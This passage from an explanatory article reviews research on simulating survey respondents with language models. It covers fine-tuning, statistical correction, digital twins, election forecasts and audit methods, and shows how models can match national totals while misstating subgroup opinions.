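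This is the most encouraging result for groups, and it comes from training on group figures. But the gains shrink as more data is added. A quarter of the training data produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07. That would be about 80,000 questions, each with results for every group.

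### When the wrong country works almost as well

The evidence on training with national results is less encouraging. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries to 150 World Values Survey questions, then tested the models on other countries and other questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one.

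The table shows the Wasserstein distance for Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight African countries, none of which was in the training data.

| Questions | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| New | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

When the prompt named a random country, the model still kept 78% of its improvement on familiar questions and 96% on new ones. It had mostly learned how people in any country tend to spread their answers across the options. Cao and colleagues correctly point out that the country's name mattered more after training than before, but it still mattered very little on new questions.

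All the models made countries look more alike than they are, both before and after training. Training halved the average error of Llama 3 8B Instruct but made the differences between countries even smaller, which someone looking only at the average error would miss. The training data contained nothing about groups within a country, so a better national figure for Kenya is no evidence of how well the model simulates Kenya's minorities.

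### Learning from a pilot of 74 people

A researcher can also fine-tune a model on a pilot, a small first round of the survey. *Beyond the Mean* used answers from 74 of the 1,466 people in a South Korean survey on true and false COVID-19 claims as the pilot, and simulated the other 1,392 people. Each person's score was the average accuracy rating they gave the true claims minus the average they gave the false ones. The distance between the simulated and human scores was 0.17 with the best fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B, and 0.48 with the better of two persona prompts that used no pilot data.

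That distance was larger within each political group, and two other measures were also worse for conservatives and liberals. The first, for which 1 is perfect, is how well the simulation reproduced the correlations between people's scores and 12 of their characteristics, such as age and open-mindedness. The second is the correlation between each person's real and simulated scores.

| Group | People | Relationships reproduced | Real and simulated scores |
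|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Men | 719 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Women | 673 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Aged 20–39 | 475 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Aged 40–54 | 483 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Aged 55–69 | 434 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The confidence interval for conservatives on the first measure is wide, from 0.00 to 0.65, but even its upper end is below the figure for everyone. If the pilot had the same political mix as the rest of the survey, it included only about 11 conservatives for the model to learn from. The result comes from one pilot and one training run, so another 74 people might have produced a different pattern. The group figures also cover only the best simulator, so they can't show whether fine-tuning widened or narrowed the gap between conservatives and everyone else.

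### Adding back the average error

Statistical correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its results. The researcher asks a small sample of real people the question, simulates the same people, and measures how far off the model was. In its simplest form,

corrected figure = model's average for everyone + (human average − model's average in the small sample).

Suppose the model estimates national support for a policy at 60%. In a sample of 100 people, 48% support it, but the model's estimate for those people is 55%. The corrected national estimate is 60 + (48 − 55) = 53%. A more flexible version multiplies both of the model's averages by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human sample's average, 48%.

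Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They estimated Americans' average calorie intake and the average answers to two Pew questions, one on living standards and one on the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. With the flexible version and 100 human answers, the errors fell to 3% to 5%.

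The estimates relied mostly on the human answers. The average weight on the model was about 0.3 for living standards, 0.15 for calories and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At best, adding the model to the 100 interviews helped as much as 14 more interviews would have, and on the Supreme Court question it helped as much as one to three more.

### A correction that changes nothing

Now apply the simple correction to the invented country from earlier, whose three groups make up 60%, 27% and 13% of its adults. The model's figures for them are off by +5, 0 and −23.1 points. In a human sample with the same mix of groups, the average gap between human and model answers is

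0.60 × (−5) + 0.27 × 0 + 0.13 × 23.1 = −3 + 0 + 3 = 0.

The correction adds zero to the national figure, which was already right, and leaves every group's figure as wrong as before.

| | Largest group (60%) | Middle group (27%) | Smallest group (13%) | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50.6% |
| Model | 45% | 60% | 56.9% | 50.6% |
| Model with national correction | 45% | 60% | 56.9% | 50.6% |
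| Model with a correction for each group | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50.6% |

A national correction applied to every group subtracts the same amount from each group's error. This would fix a model that was 8 points too high for every group. But it can't change the differences between groups, so it doesn't help when the model compresses or exaggerates them.

Krsteski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the diet survey. They applied the same correction to everyone and checked seven groups. The error fell by a third to a half in six of them, including men, where it fell from 13.9% to 8.7%. For women, the seventh group, it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The average error for the two sexes, weighted by the number of people in each, fell only from 9.1% to 8.0%, while the error in the overall figure fell from 7.0% to 3.3%. They warn that when human data are sparse or unrepresentative, a correction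 can pull results towards majority patterns and leave minorities' answers wrong.

A correction can also make a good estimate worse, because it brings in the sampling error of the human answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, people rated the accuracy of the false claims at 2.04 on average. One persona prompt had produced 2.01, and the correction moved it to 2.12. The researcher also can't base the correction on the same people whose answers were used to fine-tune the model, because a model that has memorised those answers shows no error on them.

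Newer methods use more of the model's output. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model each question several times and train a separate program to predict the human answer from all the replies. This reduced the error in population averages by up to 58%, and the error for individuals by 24% and 27% on two collections of survey questions. The program still has to learn from human answers, so if few of them come from a small group, it has little data on the model's errors about that group.

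### How many interviews would the smallest group need?

Only human answers from within the smallest group can reveal the 23-point error. If support there is really 80%, a margin of error of 5 points requires

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 interviews.

The researcher doesn't know the 80% in advance, so it is safer to plan for the 384 people that an even split requires. A random national sample would need about 2,950 people to include that many members of a group that makes up 13% of the population.

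Detecting a large error takes far fewer interviews. With 50 interviews, the margin is about 11 points, which is enough to expose an error of 23 points. A researcher could check many groups with small samples and save larger samples for the groups where the model fails.

### Giving the model more than demographics

Another approach is to tell the model much more about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their General Social Survey answers, and leaves the questions it has to predict out of the prompt.

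| Information in the prompt | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Studies often report such results as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports scores of about 85% with interviews and 70% with demographics from the original 2024 version. These scores sound more impressive than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the current figures (59.3 / 79.5).

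The extra information also cut the typical error in a question's national average from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, and most gaps in accuracy between groups narrowed. The next table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups the model predicted best and worst.

| Groups compared | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
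| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column matters because some groups answer less consistently than others, so nobody could predict all of them equally well. By that standard, the combined prompt left only small gaps by ideology, education or income, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gap by race ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points across prompt types, and was significantly wider with the interview alone than with demographics.

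These are gaps in how often the model predicts individuals correctly, not errors in each group's percentages. The percentages could still be biased if the wrong predictions lean in one direction.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had less success with digital twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They gave each twin one person's answers to 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. With this detail, the twins captured differences between people better, but the correlation between twin and human answers was only about 0.2. The twins' individual answers were not significantly closer to the human ones than those of personas with only demographics, and their population averages were no better. The researchers calculated that an average based on twins was about as accurate as the average answer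 of ten people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.

The two studies used different models and scores, and the kind of question probably matters too. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. The interviews did not help predict choices in economic games, which are less like anything in an interview. Peng and colleagues asked about many new situations, such as whether people would share a particular article. In a study of pensions, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), agents that had people's survey answers varied more realistically than agents with only demographics, but both leaned too much towards the middle of the scale.

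Twins could in principle reduce the number of interviews needed for a correction. If the synthetic sample is very large and the weight is ideal, the formula that Krsteski and colleagues use implies that the number falls from n to n × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between synthetic and human answers. With the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, 384 interviews become

384 × (1 − 0.2²) = 369.

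The twins would save 15 interviews. A higher correlation would save more, but the twins would still need detailed information from every person they copy.

### What have larger models changed?

Larger models simulate populations better on average. In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each doubling of the parameter count raised scores by roughly the same amount. More reasoning before answering made no meaningful difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored best overall, but when the models simulated specific groups instead of whole populations, its score fell more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

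Model size mattered less after fine-tuning. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the distance on the Pew questions was 0.094 for Llama 3 70B and 0.096 for Mistral 7B, although the larger model might have done better with more careful tuning. Cao and colleagues found no clear effect of size. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted how individual Taiwanese voters answered 14 questions from their demographics and their answers to 28 other questions. A model with 27 billion parameters was right 52.1% of the time, and one with 120 billion was right 51.3%.

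Newer models and larger synthetic samples haven't solved the problem either. Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 than from GPT-4.1. In tests by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than GPT-4o mini but no better at using two attributes at once. In the most recent study, by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 with only demographics was about one point more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, and its answers varied only 70% as much as people's. Answers from the older GPT-4o varied nearly as much as people's. When Verasight used ten times as many synthetic people, its errors by party barely changed.

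The information in the prompt partly limits accuracy. Ku and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on real voters' demographics, and it was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. Even an ideal model couldn't predict most individual opinions well from age, education and party. It could still get every group's percentages right, but it would need information about how the group answers, which comes from people in the group.

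### The groups with the least data

These repairs are therefore harder to make for some groups than for others. Pew's surveys include thousands of white Protestants, which is plenty for training a model to simulate them or for checking its answers. The surveys include few Orthodox Christians, and the fine-tuning by Suh and colleagues helped that group less than almost any other. If surveys don't record a group separately, there may be no data for training a model to simulate it.

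A researcher with a fixed budget can interview more people from small groups and fewer from large ones. In the invented country, a random sample of 500 would include about 65 members of the smallest group, which gives a margin of error of almost 10 points at 80% support. Taking 250 of the interviews from that group would cut the margin to 5 points. Weighting would restore the right mix for the national figure, but that figure would have a somewhat larger margin of error.

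This requires researchers to know in advance which groups to look for and to be able to find them, which is hardest for the groups that models have the least information about. Once 250 members of a group have answered a question, the researcher has a usable estimate of the group's opinion without the simulation. The model can then be useful only for questions those people were not asked, and nobody has checked its answers to those questions.

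## When is an aggregate match enough, and what should be tested when it is not?

Supporters of aggregate validation argue that a method's validity depends on its use, and that many clients need only the national result. If that result is right, errors about subgroups such as Orthodox Christians or young Republicans do these clients no harm.

Clients already use opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to take, to estimate totals. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy explains that these polls may match carefully drawn random samples on whether adults approve of the president. But they have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behaviors such as military service. Supporters of synthetic respondents ask clients to accept them for totals too.

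Pollsters also model opinion where they have few interviews, often using multilevel regression and poststratification. First, a statistical model predicts people's answers from characteristics such as age, education and state, pulling the estimate for a group with few interviews towards those for similar groups. If eight of the ten people interviewed in a group favor a policy, but the answers of similar people suggest 60%, the estimate falls between 60% and 80%. The fewer the interviews, the closer it is to 60%. Then the analyst averages the predictions, weighting each type of person by their number in the census. A published figure for a small state may therefore rest mostly on interviews with people who live elsewhere.

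The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, commissioned a task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). Rothschild and colleagues accept that filling gaps with a language model resembles this technique. But the older technique starts from human answers and states its assumptions, while a prompted model may go beyond the human data in ways nobody can inspect. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where simulation would save the most money.

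Despite these differences, a client can accept an opaque method if it repeatedly gets the totals right on questions whose results could not have been available to the model.

### Asking for percentages instead of people

The case is stronger if the model states the percentages itself. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which had about 60,000 respondents. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it for the group's percentages.

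The direct estimate was closer to the human distribution in 77.3% of the comparisons. Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for the simulated individuals. It also took one request instead of 20. The simulated individuals sometimes did better when nearly everyone in the real group agreed, because nearly all the simulated individuals gave the same answer too.

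The errors of the direct estimates were also fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model to predict the size of the error from the question's wording, the group and the type of prompt. On questions left out of its training, it explained 53% of the variation in the error. The same approach failed for simulated individuals, where it was less accurate than always guessing the average error. For direct estimates, a pollster could therefore use the language model where the expected error is small and interview people where it is large. Gong and colleagues expect models to be most valuable when used this way, to supplement surveys rather than replace them.

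This is a better argument for simulation than a good average score, but it has limits. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's average answer was 4.6 points further off for conservatives than for moderates, and 6.5 points further off for very conservative people. The study compared group figures, so it doesn't show how accurate the national totals would have been. The survey was also public seven months before the model's training data ended, so the model may have done better because it had memorized some of the results. A pollster also needs human answers to many questions before they can predict the model's errors on the next one.

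### High scores on one-sided questions

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated 1,482 Chileans whom a research center had interviewed face to face in 2024. One set of personas listed details such as region, age and occupation, and another added ideology and interest in politics. The study then measured how often each persona's answers matched the real person's.

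Three models, including GPT-4o, were right 94% of the time about trust in political parties, but all 13 models were right only 44 to 55% of the time about the country's current economic situation. GPT-4o mini scored even lower on whether democracy is always preferable. Accuracy was slightly higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest group, and the study found no clear difference between men and women or between urban and rural residents. It did not compare people by education or income.

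The result on trust is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that a model gives everyone the same answer, and that a share p of real people gave that answer. Its accuracy is then p. Its precision, which measures how often each answer the model gives is correct, weighted by how common that answer is among real people, is p × p. For GPT-4o, the study reports these figures:

| Question | Accuracy | Accuracy squared | Precision reported |
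|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political parties | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| Trust in Congress | 0.893 | 0.797 | 0.797 |

Apart from rounding, these are the scores a model would get by giving the same answer for all 1,482 people. The model correctly predicted that most Chileans distrust their parties, and its topline would be only 6 points off, which many clients would accept. But it apparently missed everyone who held the less common view. A researcher could get the same 94% without a language model by assigning everyone the most common answer from the last survey.

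### Elections that hadn't happened yet

The fairest test of an aggregate estimate uses an outcome that doesn't exist yet when the model makes the estimate. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test for 14 competitive races. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million voter types, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and current party loyalties. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each side. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

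| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. An 8-point error in the margin means each party's share is off by 4 points, because any share one party loses goes to the other.

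Some of the error came from a lean that all the races shared. Removing the average lean leaves

√(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls.

About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller overall lean. With only 14 races, the remaining difference of 0.9 points and the one additional winner called could easily be due to chance. Verasight used preliminary returns from two days after the election, so the figures may change slightly.

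The synthetic forecasts were less accurate than the polls, but might reasonably be used for a rough forecast in a state without polls. It is less clear how much GPT-6 Sol contributed to their accuracy, because the personas already reflected how each state had voted in 2024. A fair baseline would shift those 2024 results by the change in national party loyalties, without using a language model.

Even so, the forecasts were unreliable for groups. The predicted differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 with a survey of actual voters, but they were too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups that campaigns often most want to understand.

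The overall lean is also hard to predict. Jonaitis and colleagues gave their personas life stories, memories of events and, in some cases, recent news, then used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate the 2026 vote for the House of Representatives. They put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Their method leaned towards Democrats, while the other method leaned towards Republicans, so users can't correct the results by subtracting a known bias.

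Elections are also among the easiest subjects for a model. In the digital-twin experiment by Morris and colleagues, accuracy on the congressional vote did not carry over to less familiar questions. A good election forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model's aggregate result on an unfamiliar issue is accurate.

### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts something countable that hasn't happened yet, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, while a measurement has to correspond to something that exists now. Recht sees nothing wrong with using models to forecast. Many experts predict elections from presidential approval and economic growth, without asking anyone how they will vote. Such a forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't measure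 opinion.

What counts as validation depends on whether the simulated figure is a forecast or a measurement. Election forecasts can be checked against the vote count, and a method that does well over many elections has earned some trust even if nobody understands why it works. There is no official count of how many people support a cap on rents unless a referendum is held, so the only way to check that figure is to ask people. A company that validates its method on elections and then sells figures on public attitudes is using its forecasting record as evidence that it can measure opinion.

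Recht also criticizes human surveys, which can estimate what percentage of people choose an answer without establishing what the answer means to them. He asks which was right when Pew's digital twins disagreed with its human panel. That is a reasonable question on subjects where people hide their views. On most other subjects, clients want to know what people would answer if asked, and a well-run survey measures that directly.

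### Which test supports which claim?

A synthetic sample can support some claims and not others, so the test has to fit the claim. The baselines in the table are simple methods that don't simulate respondents. If the synthetic sample does no better than the baseline, the simulation has added nothing.

| Claim | Test | Simple baseline to beat | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national total is right | Error on totals that were not public when the model's training ended | The last similar poll, or one direct question to the model | National totals |
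| The level in a group is right | Error within that group, compared with sampling noise | The national total, used for every group | Enough interviews in the group |
| The difference between two groups is right | How many real differences the model reproduces, misses or reverses | No difference, or a statistical model trained on human answers | Enough interviews in both groups |
| Two questions are related as they are among people | Correlations, combinations of answers and regression results | Independent draws from the human totals, or a Gaussian copula | Each person's full set of answers |
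| An individual's answer is right | Match with that person's answers to questions kept out of the prompt | The most common answer, given to everyone | The same people's answers |
| The answer to a new or sensitive question is right | Comparison with a pilot on that question | The pilot's own result, or a similar older question | New interviews, plus records or private forms where people may hide their views |

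Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the one above it. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high for both women and men, the difference between them is exactly right but both levels are wrong. Likewise, a sample can reproduce the correlation between two opinions while overstating support for both.

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet, and it applies where simulation would be most useful. A pilot survey large enough to check a new total already provides an estimate of it. Simulation can therefore save money only if a check on some questions is good evidence about others, and this assumption is the weak point in every audit.

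### Checks that need no interviews

Neumann and colleagues propose two checks that can detect some faults before anyone pays for human data. The first tests whether the model's answers are logically consistent. If its average rating is 3 for men and 5 for women, its rating for the average person must lie between 3 and 5. The second compares the model's answers with what people who know the subject would expect. For example, men and women should agree on "A circle is round", but probably not on claims about abortion.

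Neumann and colleagues tried the checks on a fact-checking task, which was to rate how much harm a claim could do to particular groups. In an earlier version of the study, they report running the logical check on every combination of four models, four prompt wordings for a neutral or average view, and four divisive topics. Only about a fifth of the 64 combinations passed. In the rest, the supposedly neutral rating was more extreme than the ratings for both men and women.

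In the second check, three versions of GPT-3.5 and Amazon's Titan model simulated men and women who disagreed about how harmful obviously harmless statements were. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large avoided that mistake but showed no significant gender difference on abortion, so no model met both expectations. The published version tested nine models and also tried fine-tuning them and putting examples in the prompt, but no model passed the full assessment with any of these methods.

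These models are mostly old, but the checks are easy enough to repeat on any new one. The checks are better for ruling out a simulation than for validating it. If a model fails the logical check, at least one of its figures must be wrong. But a model that gives every group the same answer passes perfectly, because the average then equals every group's figure.

The earlier version included a third check, whether a model's answers stay stable when its developer updates it. Between the first and last versions of GPT-3.5, the ratings given on behalf of men for claims about Black Americans moved by about 2 points on average on the rating scale. An audit therefore covers only the model version the researcher tested.

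### An audit using old questions

A survey company that holds real people's earlier answers can run a more demanding test. Wang and colleagues outline an audit in which the company first lists every kind of estimate it plans to report and how accurate each must be. It then hides some of each person's answers and simulates them with three kinds of prompt. The first contains only the person's other answers, the second adds that person's demographic profile, and the third adds someone else's profile instead.

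The comparison shows whether the profile helps, and whether it has to belong to the person being simulated. The company also runs the regrouping test, which separates answers based on the individual from answers based on the demographic label. It compares the language model with a statistical model trained on the same information. For each attribute and type of question, it counts how many real differences between groups the language model reproduces, misses and reverses.

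Counting reversed group differences matters because the average error can fall while the number of reversals rises. In the Pew survey, adding people's own profiles reduced the average error in Llama 3.1 8B's group differences by 1.9 points. But it also made the model reverse 104 more of the 1,281 real differences, meaning its simulated answers showed the wrong group as more supportive of a policy. A researcher who looked only at the average error would have preferred the version with more reversals.

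If several prompts are accurate enough, the audit calls for the one that reveals least about the people in the survey. In the Pew sample, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of people, eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%. For the open-weight models, profiles from census records or invented personas improved national totals about as much as people's own profiles did. A company that sells only totals therefore has little reason to give the model its respondents' demographic records.

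Wang and colleagues warn that their audit could become a formality. It tests models on questions that people have already answered, and a model may rely even more on demographic labels when the questions are new.

### What the pollsters' association asks for

The AAPOR task force doesn't set a universal pass mark. Rothschild and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate four properties of each use. For synthetic respondents, validity means that the answers resemble those of real people in the target population and contain no impossible combinations. Performance is accuracy, measured in a way that suits the product. A company that publishes percentages should compare distributions, while one that releases individual records should show that each answer is accurate. Sensitivity is how much the results change with the model or prompt, and reliability is whether they stay the same when the researcher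 repeats the work later.

When synthetic respondents replace people, the task force considers it ideal to include at least some human respondents in the same study. It also warns researchers not to assume that success at one task will carry over to another, or that past success will continue.

The short list of required disclosures covers what the AI did, whether and how humans checked its output, and how many people answered. Researchers must also label synthetic data clearly and should not call it a "poll" or a "survey". The task force recommends against reporting the number of AI runs, because the runs aren't independent and their number is a poor guide to quality. It also offers a longer list for work that others may want to reproduce, including the model version, dates, prompts, settings and known biases, and urges journals to require it. As of May 2026, the association's members had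 yet to vote on the required items.

These rules address a real problem. According to *ai polls are fake polls*, the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were language models run by the company Aaru. Another organization, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 AI agents to 373 human respondents. By the usual formula, 373 people give a margin of error of 5.1 points. Counting the agents as people would reduce the margin to 4.4 points, even though no more people had answered. The task force's example statement for synthetic data says that no margin of error can be calculated from such data.

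Readers learn from disclosure that nobody was interviewed, but not whether the figures are right. The rules require researchers to report how they validated the output but let them choose the method. A company could comply by reporting that its toplines matched a national survey, even if its customers mainly use the figures for subgroups.

### One audit from question to verdict

Suppose a housing charity has 40 new questions about rents, construction and property taxes. It can afford to ask real people 12 of them and wants to simulate answers to the other 28. It plans to publish total support for each policy and the difference between renters and homeowners. The figures in this example are invented.

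Before collecting any answers, the charity writes down the model version, the prompt and the pass marks. The totals may be off by at most 4 points on average, and no single total by more than 10, because larger errors could change which policies the charity campaigns for. The difference between renters and homeowners may be off by at most 6 points on average, and the simulation may not reverse any statistically clear difference of 5 points or more.

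The simulation also has to beat a baseline for each claim. The baseline for totals is the model's answer when asked once, directly, what percentage of adults support the policy, and the baseline for differences is the assumption that renters and homeowners support it at the same rate.

The charity picks the 12 questions at random and puts them to 1,000 renters and 1,000 homeowners. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about 3 points for each group and 4.4 points for the difference between them. Renters make up 35% of adults and homeowners 65%, so the charity weights the answers accordingly. On a cap on rent increases, it finds:

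| | Renters | Homeowners | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 74% | 52% | 59.7% | 22 points |
| Synthetic respondents | 66% | 58% | 60.8% | 8 points |
| Size of the error | 8 points | 6 points | 1.1 points | 14 points |

It does the same for the other 11 questions and compares the results with the pass marks:

| Claim | Pass mark | Synthetic result | Baseline result | Verdict |
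|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, average error | 4 points or less | 2.6 points | 4.4 points | Pass |
| Totals, largest error | 10 points or less | 5.8 points | 9.5 points | Pass |
| Differences, average error | 6 points or less | 11.3 points | 12.1 points | Fail |
| Real differences reversed | None | 2 of 9 | None | Fail |

The charity can publish simulated totals for the other 28 questions, labeled as synthetic and accompanied by the audit results. It can't publish simulated differences between renters and homeowners. For those, it needs more interviews or a separate correction for each group based on human answers.

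If the charity now tries ten more prompts on the same 12 questions and keeps whichever passes, passing is no longer good evidence that the prompt works, because one of the ten may pass by luck. A revised prompt needs to be tested on new questions.

The 12 questions are evidence about the other 28 because they were chosen at random. If the charity had picked the most familiar ones, the simulation would probably have looked more accurate than it was. A random sample can still miss large errors. If seven of the 40 totals had errors above 10 points, a random 12 would miss all seven about 6% of the time. Passing therefore supports the claim that most of the remaining totals are close, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is.

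### Would a perfect match make it a poll?

Some pollsters would object to simulated responses even if they passed every test. Kennedy expects that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says a core point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views". In her account, polls give the public a voice by letting leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. Rothschild and colleagues similarly distinguish a generated answer, which is an estimate of what someone might say, from a survey answer, which is something a person actually said.

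Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't make voting unnecessary. The objection applies most clearly to figures presented as the public's views. It is much weaker when a toothpaste company uses simulated responses to choose a flavor, because the company has no obligation to consult the public.

Pew draws its sample from a list of home addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of being asked, even though a typical poll interviews about a thousand adults and most people never take part in one. Those who are asked can give answers nobody expected. If the public changes its mind next month, a new poll can detect the change even if the pollsters don't know the reason for it. A simulation can detect it only if someone gives the model the relevant news and the model correctly predicts how people reacted.
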